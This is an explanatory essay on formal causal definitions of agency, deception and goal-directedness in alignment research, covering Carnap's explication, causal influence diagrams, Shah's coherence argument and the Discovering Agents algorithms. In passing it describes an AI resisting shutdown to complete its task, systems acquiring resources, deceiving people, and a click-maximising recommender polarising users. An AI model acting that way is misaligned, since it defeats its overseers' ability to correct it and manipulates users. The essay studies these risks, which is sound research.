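# How alignment researchers received formal definitions of agency, deception and goal-directedness

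## What a formal definition is for, and the causal models these definitions use

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, use the concepts of agency, deception and goal-directedness to describe how such systems might do harm. Since 2022 a small group of researchers around Google DeepMind, Imperial College London and the University of Oxford has published a mathematical definition of each. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way, and deception as one agent intentionally causing another to hold a false belief. They call a system goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its behaviour better than chance by assuming that it pursues some goal. All three definitions use causal models, which are graphs of variables, with probabilities, from which one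 can work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system from outside.

The need for definitions is practical. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) collects warnings that agentic AI systems could harm individuals, disrupt society or cause a catastrophe, and points out that safety testers and writers on governance already look for agency. One common worry is that an agent will deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but people who share this worry disagree about which systems the words "agent", "deceive" and "goal" fit. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that recommends posts to get as many clicks as it can, where polarising posts make a user's clicks easier to predict. One observer might call this manipulation in the service of a goal, while another might call it a sorting routine with an unfortunate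 side effect. Even if they agree about every line of code and every click, more data will not settle their disagreement, because they lack a shared rule for applying these words.

### Explication, and the charge of changing the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called supplying such a rule "explication", which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one meant to serve the same purpose better. According to the *Methodology* supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, explication starts with examples and informal remarks that pick out which use of the old word is meant. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend". Anyone defining deception faces the same choice, since the word covers a lying witness, a misleading chart and a moth that looks like bark, and one exact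 definition need not fit them all.

Carnap judged an explication by four criteria, each a matter of degree: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. His example was the replacement of "warmer", which people judge by feel, with temperature. Pinder (2018) applies the criteria to this case in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. The new concept is similar to the old one because the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. It is exact because thermometers provide explicit rules for its use. It is fruitful because it appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, which relates temperature to pressure and volume. Both the rules and the laws are simple.

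Carnap required a formal concept to fit most, but not all, ordinary uses of the term it replaces. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both, and physicists don't consider this a fault in the thermometer. Carnap allowed even large departures from ordinary use when they made a concept more useful. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, against the common usage of the time, because the narrower concept served their research better. Commentators usually read Carnap as ranking fruitfulness above his other three criteria.

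Maher (2007) argues in *Explication Defended* that a definition of this kind cannot be false, because it states how its author will use a term. It can still be a bad definition if it differs too much from the old concept to serve the same purposes, or if its author confused two old concepts. Carnap made the second mistake in parts of the first edition of his book on probability. Scientists who say that evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean either that the hypothesis is now probable, above some threshold, or that it is more probable than before, and Carnap failed to separate the two. If the threshold is 0.9 and new evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 0.99 to 0.95, the evidence confirms the hypothesis in the first sense but counts against it in the second. Several exact concepts can therefore replace one vague concept for different purposes, and on Carnap's view none of them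 is the correct one. Likewise, one can ask which of several rival definitions of goal-directedness is better for a given use, but there may be no further question about which is right.

The best-known objection came from the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson in 1963. He argued that giving an exact scientific substitute to someone puzzled by an everyday concept does not address the puzzle. He said this was to "change the subject", and compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Strawson applied the objection to Carnap's own example of warmth. The same object can feel warm to one man and cold to another, and people have wondered whether it is therefore really neither. A thermometer reading does not resolve that puzzle. *Changing the Subject* (Sundell 2020) states the general objection that a person who asks about F's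 and is told about G's has not had an answer. In alignment research, someone might ask whether a system deceives people and be told whether it meets certain conditions in a causal model.

Carnap answered that many such puzzles come from the looseness of ordinary language and disappear once people state them precisely. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, and said nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome (a machine that cuts very thin slices) of evading the question of how to use the pocketknife. Maher thinks this reply fails, and he is right about the analogy, because Strawson's inquirer was asking about the everyday concept, while the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives.

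Maher's own defence is more modest. Working with the exact concept does not by itself answer the everyday question, but it helps in three ways. First, trying to state the question exactly often exposes a gap in it. Second, if the exact concept has matched the everyday one in other cases, there is some reason to expect a match in this one. Third, a proof about the exact concept can be translated back into ordinary words, where people can check whether it still convinces them. Maher's example is an old claim that finding a thing that is both F and G makes a law of the form "all F are G" more probable. Trying to formalise the claim showed that the answer depends on what else the investigator already knew, which the claim had left out.

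How much Strawson's objection matters for AI depends on what people use a formal definition for. An engineer who wants to know which of two training methods is safer can, like the bacteriologist, use any concept that predicts harm. But public warnings about AI use "deceive" in its everyday sense. If a developer announces that a system is not deceptive, and means only that it doesn't meet a narrow technical definition, listeners will assume that it doesn't deceive in the everyday sense, which nobody has tested.

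### A causal model of a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues argue for stating these definitions in causal terms because pursuing a goal means having a particular kind of effect on one's surroundings. They add that this view is common but not universal among philosophers. In their running example, a mouse sits in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees the cheese and moves left or right. Three variables describe the situation: S, the side on which the cheese lies; D, the direction in which the mouse moves; and T, whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from causes to effects. S influences D because the mouse sees the cheese, and S and D together determine T.

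A causal model consists of this graph and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Suppose that the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The probability of any complete course of events is then a product of three factors:

P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability that the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left and the mouse eats is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

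The model is causal because it also covers interference from outside. If an onlooker who cannot see the cheese sees the mouse go left, the onlooker can infer that the cheese is probably on the left, because the mouse usually goes where the cheese is. The chance that the mouse eats is then 0.8. If somebody instead picks the mouse up and puts it on the left square, its position carries no information about the cheese, and the chance that it eats is 0.5. In the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework these papers follow, this second case is do(D = left). *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the operation on the graph as cutting every arrow that leads into the variable, fixing its value, and leaving everything else as it was. In the formula, the factor P(D | S) drops out. Moving the cheese instead of the mouse, do(S = left),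 leaves the link between them intact, so the mouse still follows the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

These answers depend on which variables the person drawing the graph chooses. If that person leaves out S and draws a single arrow from D to T, the model wrongly gives 0.8 for the mouse that somebody has moved by hand.

Another kind of question is about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For example, if the mouse went right and got nothing, would it have eaten if it had gone left? Answering this takes a structural causal model, in which all the randomness is in background variables and fixed rules determine everything else from them. For the mouse, one background variable could be where the cheese is placed, and another could be whether the mouse is alert (with probability 0.8) or muddled, in which case it goes the wrong way. First, we infer the background variables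 from what happened. The mouse went right and found nothing, so the cheese was on the left and the mouse was muddled. Then we set D to left, and finally we work out the consequence, which is that the mouse eats with probability 1. The plain intervention gave 0.5 because it made no use of what had happened. Concepts such as intention and harm seem to need this kind of comparison between what an agent did and what would have followed if it had done otherwise.

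### Decisions, utilities and a second agent

So far, nothing in the model distinguishes the mouse's movement from the weather. A causal influence diagram distinguishes them by sorting variables into decisions, utilities and chance events. Here D is a decision and S is a chance event. A utility variable, U, depends on T and is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A utility function assigns such numbers to outcomes to represent how much someone thinks the agent wants each one. An arrow into a decision marks what the agent knows when it decides.

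The diagram gives no probabilities for the decision itself. Those come from a policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions from what it observes, which can include chance. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6. Always going towards the cheese scores 1, always going away scores −1, and tossing a coin scores 0. Once a policy is specified, the diagram is an ordinary causal model again, and every calculation above can be done in the same way.

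Engineers had used influence diagrams for decades to help people make decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues used them to predict what a machine-learning system would have an incentive to do once trained on an objective. In their diagram of the recommender, one path leads from the posts to the user's opinions and from there to clicks. A system that maximises clicks could therefore get more clicks by shifting the user's opinions, and a designer can see this before training the system.

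When a model has more than one agent, each agent has its own decisions and utilities. Suppose the grid has a second mouse, which cannot see the cheese but can see which way the first mouse goes, and the mice must share the cheese if both reach it. How well each mouse's policy does now depends on the other's. Hammond and colleagues call such a model a causal game. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, rather than a single best policy. A structural causal game puts the randomness into background variables, as before, so it can also be used to answer questions about what would have happened. The group's definition of deception uses structural causal games.

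Outside interference is more complicated when there are several agents, as an example from Hammond and colleagues shows. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and may go to university, at a cost of 1 to a hard worker and 2 to a lazy one. A job is worth 5 to the worker. The firm's hiring program can detect whether the worker has a degree, but not which type the worker is. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In one equilibrium, lazy workers never study and hard workers study half the time, while the program hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. The worker's average payoff is then 4.

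If a lottery with even odds decides who studies, its effect on the worker depends on whether the firm can respond. If the firm hears of the lottery first and adjusts its program, a degree no longer indicates character, the best rule is to hire everybody, and the worker's average payoff is 4.25. If the program keeps its old rule, the average is 3.75. To distinguish these cases, Hammond and colleagues give each object-level variable, an event such as going to university, a mechanism variable, the rule by which that event depends on its causes. An agent's policy is the mechanism variable of its decision. Arrows between mechanism variables show which rules would change in response to changes in others, and the causal definition of an agent starts from these arrows.

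### The intentional stance

None of this settles when a variable should be labelled a "decision". Causal influence diagrams are useful only if they describe the system correctly, and in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) start from the question of how anyone would know that they do. The mouse is an easy case, but for a language model or a recommender, calling one variable a decision and another a utility already amounts to saying that the system wants something.

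Many of these authors use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance to justify this. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes it as a strategy for predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Any system that one can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Dennett compared this strategy with two others: the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from a system's physical make-up, and the design stance, which predicts it from what somebody built the system to do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for alignment readers, illustrates the design stance with computer users, who think about the interface and almost never about the physics underneath unless something has gone wrong.

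Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) note in a footnote to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that a causal graph can represent the physical stance and an influence diagram the intentional stance. On this reading, the second model of the mouse describes the same animal and movements as the first but takes a different stance. The new labels are worth adding if they help to predict what the mouse does.

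This turns an old metaphysical question into one that experiments can address, and it allows for degrees. It also has a weakness that matters for safety. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that runs towards anything yellow behave alike as long as all the cheese is yellow. The hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese predicts both equally well until someone puts down a lemon, when it fails for the second mouse. People who worry about AI systems mostly worry about what a system will do in conditions that nobody has tested. For them, a goal that predicts past behaviour may not be enough, and they may also want to know how the system works internally.

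### Levels of adoption, and who the authors are

If an explication's main merit is its fruitfulness, then most of the evidence for it comes from how people use it. Later work can take up a definition at five levels.

| Level of adoption | What the later work does |
|---|---|
| Cited | Mentions the paper, often in a list, without using its content |
| Paraphrased | Restates the definition in words, sometimes without all its conditions |
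| Built on in theory | Uses the formal definition in a new definition, model or theorem |
| Run as a measurement | Computes the defined quantity, or a test that follows from it, on an actual system |
| Used in a safety decision | Lets the result affect whether or how somebody trains, releases or restricts a system |

A citation count gives equal weight to a passing mention, a close engagement and an outright rejection. The introduction to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* cites Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent in a bracket of a dozen works, as evidence that causal models suit problems of ethics and safety. The same bracket includes two papers whose first author is Francis Rhys Ward, who also led the work on deception. A page later, MacDermott and colleagues explain how their approach differs from that of Kenton and colleagues, and promise a detailed comparison in an appendix.

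Who does the citing also matters. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Ryan Carey of the institute and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded a working group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models. It became the Causal Incentives Working Group. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by three members (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), puts agency, deception and goal-directedness, along with harm, blame and manipulation, on a single map of concepts that the group ties to causality.

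The publication list of the Causal Incentives Working Group shows that the papers behind these definitions share authors. Everitt co-wrote the papers defining agents, deception and the measure of goal-directedness, as well as the paper on causal games. Matt MacDermott worked on the definition of an agent before leading the work on goal-directedness. Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial College London co-wrote both the deception paper and the goal-directedness paper. When one of these papers builds on another, that is good evidence that people who know the definition well can use it, but weak evidence that it has persuaded anyone else. The overlap predates the three definitions. In 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues listed six works that had already used causal influence diagrams, and Everitt was an author of three of them.

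## What researchers wanted from a definition of goal-directedness before 2022

Before anyone in this group published a formal definition, alignment researchers had argued informally for several years about what goal-directedness is, mostly in essays and comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion website. They started from a common argument for worrying about AI, that a very capable system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. In late 2018 Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, pointed out that this argument applies only to systems that pursue goals, and asked why anyone should expect advanced AI to do so.

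### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

One popular answer relied on coherence arguments. Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. A trader can take three pennies from this person and leave them with the apple they started with. The conclusion is that anyone who cannot be exploited in this way acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Humans presumably could not exploit a superintelligent system, so many people inferred that it would be a utility maximiser, and therefore dangerous.

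Shah replied on 3 December 2018 that every system is a utility maximiser in this sense. Take any system at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step, and no system that behaves differently can score more. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

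A co-author of an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out in the comments how to correct a flaw in it. Suppose the robot's third twitch tips it off a table and ends its run with a score of 3. A robot that instead held still at the third step, then twitched as prescribed for ten more steps, would score 12. The utility function must therefore give no points after the first departure from the prescribed behavior, which leaves the second robot with 2.

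So saying that a system maximises a utility function rules out no behaviour. A slightly wrong utility function is also not always a disaster. If the function lists acceptable histories, and somebody wrongly includes one in which Shah stubs his toe, the worst result is that he stubs his toe. The description rules out more behaviour when utilities attach to states of the world, such as who holds which fruit, rather than to whole histories. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have such preferences.

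Most critics accepted the mathematics and disputed its importance. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought Shah had refuted a claim that the main proponents never made. On her reading, they assumed that an agent has goals and concluded that utility maximisation is the right way to model it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defended a weaker claim, that coherence creates a pressure towards goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had popularised the coherence arguments, objected much later that AI systems are trained on outcomes, which removes any preference for going round in circles. Another commenter called this a good argument but replied that it relied on a premise about training that no coherence theorem provides. That reply seems right, and it leaves Shah's point about the theorems intact. Shah later came to think that powerful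 systems were more likely to be goal-directed, because he had become more optimistic that deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by reward) could produce them.

### Two programs that play the same moves

If maximising some utility function is not enough, something else must distinguish a system with a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the essay Shah published just before the one on coherence, compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches through possible continuations for the best move. The other uses a table that lists the move the first program would choose in every position, so the two play identically.

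Suppose each program has two crosses in the top row and the third square is free. Both take it and win. If the rules are then reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program finds that taking the third square would lose, and plays elsewhere if it can. The other program still takes the third square, because its table lists that move, and loses. Nobody could have told the two programs apart from records of their games under the original rules.

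Shah drew from this the rough characterisation that a system is goal-directed if one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. An example is the prediction that a robot sent for coffee will resist being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

Shah also noticed that the characterisation can be read in two ways. It may mean that the goal predicts the system accurately, or only that we know so little about the system that assuming a goal is our best way to predict it, as when people explained rain by the wishes of a god until they had a better theory. On the second reading, we aren't justified in extending the prediction to extreme situations, where a poor model is most likely to fail.

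One reader observed that something goal-directed must have produced the table. Shah agreed, but said that the goal need not be inside the program. Another reader asked about "approval-directed" systems, which do whatever a human overseer would approve of. Shah had classed these as not goal-directed, and the reader asked why pleasing someone is not a goal. Shah said he would no longer refuse to call these systems goal-directed, although he still thought the distinction was important.

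He also admitted that he had no theory of which goals count, although he thought "human well-being" should and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not. The problem remained in 2025, when *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raised the question of how anyone could distinguish a player whose goal is to win a tennis match from one whose goal is to win it by a certain margin.

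### Five properties from the literature

In January 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a review of the literature on goal-directedness, in alignment and elsewhere. Their method followed Kosoy's suggestion that intuitions are to philosophy what experimental data are to science. A definition should agree with intuitions in simple cases, and it can override one only if it does well on most of the others. They extracted five properties from the literature, each with a test.

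Researchers wanted a definition to restrict the space of goals, which Shah's construction had shown to be necessary. They also wanted goals to be useful as explanations. This requirement comes from Dennett's intentional stance, which implies that describing a system by its goal should predict it better than describing its mechanism, and that this advantage should grow with goal-directedness. Ronny Fernandez had already used this idea against Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), arguing that a utility function that lists every twitch explains nothing because it is as long as a list of the twitches. Shah replied that he had considered this view and argued against it, since it may describe only the observer's ignorance.

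The third property is generalisation, which the searching program has and the table lacks. The reviewers found nobody who denied that goal-directedness involves it. Psychologists had for over fifty years drawn a similar line between goal-directed behaviour, which is flexible but takes effort, and habit, which is rigid but takes little effort. The fourth property, far-sightedness, came up almost only among writers on AI risk. Dennett would credit a system with a goal even if it looked only one step ahead, but the scenarios these writers feared involve long plans.

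The fifth property is a link with competence. A definition should require only a minimum of success, because a bad chess player is trying to win just as much as a good one. But a system should count as more goal-directed the more directly it moves towards its goal.

The reviewers said they did not necessarily share these intuitions. Shah's newsletter summarised the review as identifying properties that "should be true" of goal-directed systems. Shimi asked for a correction, and Shah changed the wording to say that the review extracted concepts from the literature.

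Shah had a more serious objection. He thought the section on explanation described reasonably well what people mean by a goal, but doubted that researchers could learn much about AI risk from a definition built on it. He would choose whichever definition made the argument for AI risk work best. In Carnap's terms, Shah wanted fruitfulness, whereas the reviewers had begun with similarity to the everyday concept. Another reader added that if no definition made the argument work, the argument was wrong, and that this would be worth knowing. Shimi answered that it would be very hard to prove that no such definition exists. He thought it more practical to formalise what people already meant and see whether the argument still worked.

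He later changed his mind, and he opens *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* by admitting the mistake. Shimi wrote it after John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, urged him to begin with uses. One use is to explain convergent subgoals, which are aims that would help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Shimi now required that a system low in goal-directedness have none of these subgoals. This is stricter than requiring a definition to match intuition, because a definition that every reader finds natural can still fail this requirement.

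### A Bayesian test of agent against device

One formal attempt already existed when Shah wrote. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treated the choice between a mechanical and an intentional description as a contest between two hypotheses. A "device" maps inputs to outputs directly. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes a best available step towards it. The observer gives each hypothesis even odds, works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

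P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it, which allows more than 100 trillion deterministic rules. An agent could want any one of the four balloons and could make mistakes with any frequency. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

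| What the triangle did | Score as device | Score as agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The odds favour an agent by more than 900 to 1 for the direct route. The 66-step route shows that an agent can be quite incompetent and still pass the test, because few devices would have reached that balloon at all.

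In another trial, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turn towards another. The device hypothesis scored 64.49, where lower is better. An agent with one fixed goal scored 92.14, but an agent allowed to change its goal scored 30.30. The same movements therefore count as those of a device or of an agent depending on which agents the observer considered beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative to the observer.

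The test avoids Shah's construction because the observer limits the possible goals in advance, here to four balloons. For a more general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every computable goal and device but halving the weight for each extra bit of description, so that a goal that just lists the system's actions gets very little weight. However, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out the best action for a goal, so the agent hypothesis can never be favoured over the device hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. To address this, they suggest penalising computing time as well.

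Neither version of the test can distinguish the two tic-tac-toe programs, because it uses only behaviour and the programs behave the same way until somebody changes the rules. Orseau and colleagues accept a similar result for the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The network picks moves without searching ahead, but they still find "it wants to win" a much simpler description than a list of its weights.

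Alignment researchers discussed the test more than they used it. The co-author who repaired Shah's construction recommended it as a way to tell real agents from trivial ones. The 2021 review described its results as partial support for Dennett, and Shah's newsletter described it as a way to formalise the intentional stance. All three paraphrased the test without running it on a new system. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024 also starts from the test's central technique, inferring a goal from behaviour.

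### Shimi's "focus"

Soon after the review, Shimi tried to turn its properties into formulas. A goal, for him, was a set of states to reach in each of many environments, and it had to be simpler to describe than the system itself, which excludes Shah's trivial goals. Each goal then received four numbers, which he called its focus:

- complexity, the length of its shortest description
- generalisation, how often the system reaches the goal across the environments, with a deduction for goals that random movement would reach anyway
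- efficiency, the number of steps the best policy needs divided by the number the system takes, so that a mouse which takes five steps to cheese four steps away scores 0.8
- explainability, how closely the system's actions match those that a policy trained on the goal would favour

Another number measured how well a simple mechanical model predicted the system. Shimi called the collection "sufficient statistics" for goal-directedness, but conceded that nobody could compute them for a real system.

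Wentworth objected that a sufficient statistic, in the technical sense, contains all the relevant information in the data, and Shimi had not argued that nothing else was relevant. The formulas were also arbitrary. Adding the same constant to the value of every action leaves the system's preferences, and so its goal, unchanged, but it changed the explainability score. For example, if shortfall is measured as a ratio, an action worth 2 points less than the best falls short by half when the best is worth 4, but by only a fiftieth after adding 96 to both. Wentworth argued that if several formulas look equally plausible, nobody yet understands the concept well enough to pick one. Each is a proxy, and will fail once somebody optimises a system to score well on it.

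After a private conversation, Shimi agreed. He compared his arguments to a set of equations with many solutions, and said he had presented one of them as the answer. He later used the episode as a warning against formalising too early, which was the main use anyone made of the focus numbers. Wentworth's objection applies to any definition whose author cannot explain why the formula must have that form.

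### The properties as a checklist

The five properties help compare later definitions, but they record what people had said, and Shah would have put usefulness for the argument about risk ahead of all of them. Neither early attempt has all five.

| Property | Question to ask of a definition | Orseau and colleagues | Shimi's focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted space of goals | Does it exclude goals that only list what the system does? | Yes, by the observer's choice of goals | Yes, by a limit on complexity |
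| Explanatory use | Does it compare a goal with a mechanical account as a predictor? | Yes, this is the whole test | Yes, with separate numbers for each |
| Generalisation | Does a high score mean that the system will pursue the goal in new conditions? | Only if the observer has seen it in such conditions | Yes, across the listed environments |
| Far-sightedness | Does the score rise with the time span of the goal? | No | No |
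| Link with competence | Does it reward efficiency but require only a little success? | Yes | Partly, since frequent failure lowers the generalisation score |

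## The definition of an agent as a system that adapts its policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

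The rock is a problem for Orseau and colleagues' test of whether a system is an agent or a device. Their test uses only a system's behavior, and the rock behaves exactly as something trying to stop the water would. Kenton and colleagues also thought the test had too little information to work with in simple settings. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, naming the choice is already so short a description that describing a goal could not be shorter.

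### A mouse on ice

Their main example is another mouse in the middle of three squares. This one can't see the cheese, and the floor is icy. D is the direction the mouse chooses, and X is the square where it ends up, which is the one it chose with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The expected utility of heading right is

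p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

A mouse that heads right gets the cheese if it reaches the right-hand square and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is on the left. If it heads left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.3.

Each variable has a mechanism variable. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of X is p, and the mechanism of U is q. An experimenter can change p or q and observe how a mouse that knows about the change behaves.

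| p (mouse lands where it aimed) | q (cheese is on the right) | Value of heading right | Value of heading left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

When the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't aim for, the mouse does best by aiming away from the cheese. It can learn about a change by trial and error, so the experimenter makes the same change to the ice in every run, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then infers its policy from many runs. Moving the mouse by hand in a single run is an intervention on X itself and gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

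### From experiments to decisions and utilities

Algorithm 1 turns experiments like these into a graph. It takes each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If so, it draws an arrow. In the mouse example, the graph has arrows to the policy from both the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese.

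These two arrows mean different things, because the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means of getting it. To capture this, the algorithm marks some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if

- the mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W when the experimenter stops W from affecting any other event, and
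- the mechanism of V no longer responds when the experimenter stops V from affecting any other event.

The arrow from the placing of the cheese to the policy is terminal. U affects no other event, so there are no effects to stop, and the mouse still responds to q. If the experimenter then makes the mouse land on a random square wherever it aims, both directions are worth 0.5, and the mouse has no reason to respond to q. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first condition, because if the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it stands, the ice makes no difference to what it should do.

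Algorithm 2 then assigns the labels. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance event. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance event. This produces the causal influence diagram that a modeller would previously have drawn by judgement. For the rock, no arrow leads from the width of the pipe to the rule that sets the rock's size, so the graph contains no decision and no agent.

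Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. Experimenters must be able to give any variable any rule for responding to its causes. Agents must respond to every change with an optimal policy, and must always break ties in the same way. Only decisions may have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them. Each agent's decisions must lead to its own utilities, and these must not be connected to another agent's. The proof therefore shows that the algorithms find the agents in a system that already contains them, but not that everything they find deserves to be called an agent. Kenton and colleagues warn that under weaker assumptions the algorithms may find decisions where there are none.

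The last assumption fails in some fairly ordinary cases. If a robot and a person share the same utility, as in a well-known proposal for training helpful robots, the algorithm merges them into one agent. If an agent can affect its own payoff only through how another agent responds to its policy, the algorithm classifies its decision as a chance event.

Of the five properties in the 2021 review, this definition best captures generalisation, since a system must respond to new conditions to count as an agent. It leaves out far-sightedness. It is also all-or-nothing, so a system that barely adapts and one that adapts perfectly are both agents, although the proof covers only perfect adaptation.

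### Thermostats and frozen policies

If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

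Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The trained policy generally does not, because it would stay the same even if its actions began to have different effects. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The result is still awkward for safety work, because the trained system is what companies release and what most people have in mind when they worry about AI agents.

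The words "in general" allow for exceptions, and language models may be one. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. The same is true of a language model. Suppose that a model with fixed weights controls a room's temperature with two buttons, and it starts pressing the other button after a message informs it that somebody has swapped the wires. If its policy is the complete rule from everything it reads to everything it does, the policy has not changed, because the rule already covered this message. If its policy is only the rule for picking a button given the temperature, the policy has changed, and the model is an agent even without its training process. The definition does not specify which of these to use. The group's definition of deception has the same problem because it uses this account of agency.

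### The actor and the critic

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano privately questioned whether conclusions drawn from causal influence diagrams were reliable. His example was a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic outputs Q, a list of the rewards it expects from each possible action. The actor uses Q to choose an action, A, which affects the environment's state, S, which determines the reward, R. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's utility as Y, the value in Q for the chosen action. They model the critic's utility as W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when Y equals R.

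Suppose going left earns 2 and going right earns 5. An accurate critic lists 2 and 5, the actor goes right, and W is 0. If the critic had listed 8 for going right, W would be −9.

The system goes right to get the larger reward, so the usual analysis is wrong in any practical sense when it concludes that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. The analysis reaches that conclusion when the diagram shows the actor as a chance event and the critic as the only agent, which seems reasonable because the actor only follows advice. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility.

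If the experimenter changes the environment so that going left earns 9, an accurate critic lists 9 and 5, so the critic's policy responds to the change. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's list at 2 and 5, the actor keeps going right. The actor therefore responds to the environment only through the critic. Terminal arrows lead into both policies, so the correct diagram has two agents, and the mistake was to draw the actor as a chance event.

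This explains the error without fully answering Christiano. The usual analysis of incentives applies only to a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues left a version for several agents to future work. They get the intuitive answer from a coarser diagram without the critic, in which one agent takes an action that affects the state and the reward. They regard both diagrams as accurate, so the number of agents in a system depends on how much detail the modeller includes. On LessWrong, the discussion website where Zachary Kenton announced *Discovering Agents* (2022), Roman Leventov commented that he had modelled a textbook version of the design and also preferred a single agent, with the critic as part of its policy.

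### A recommender that had seemed safe

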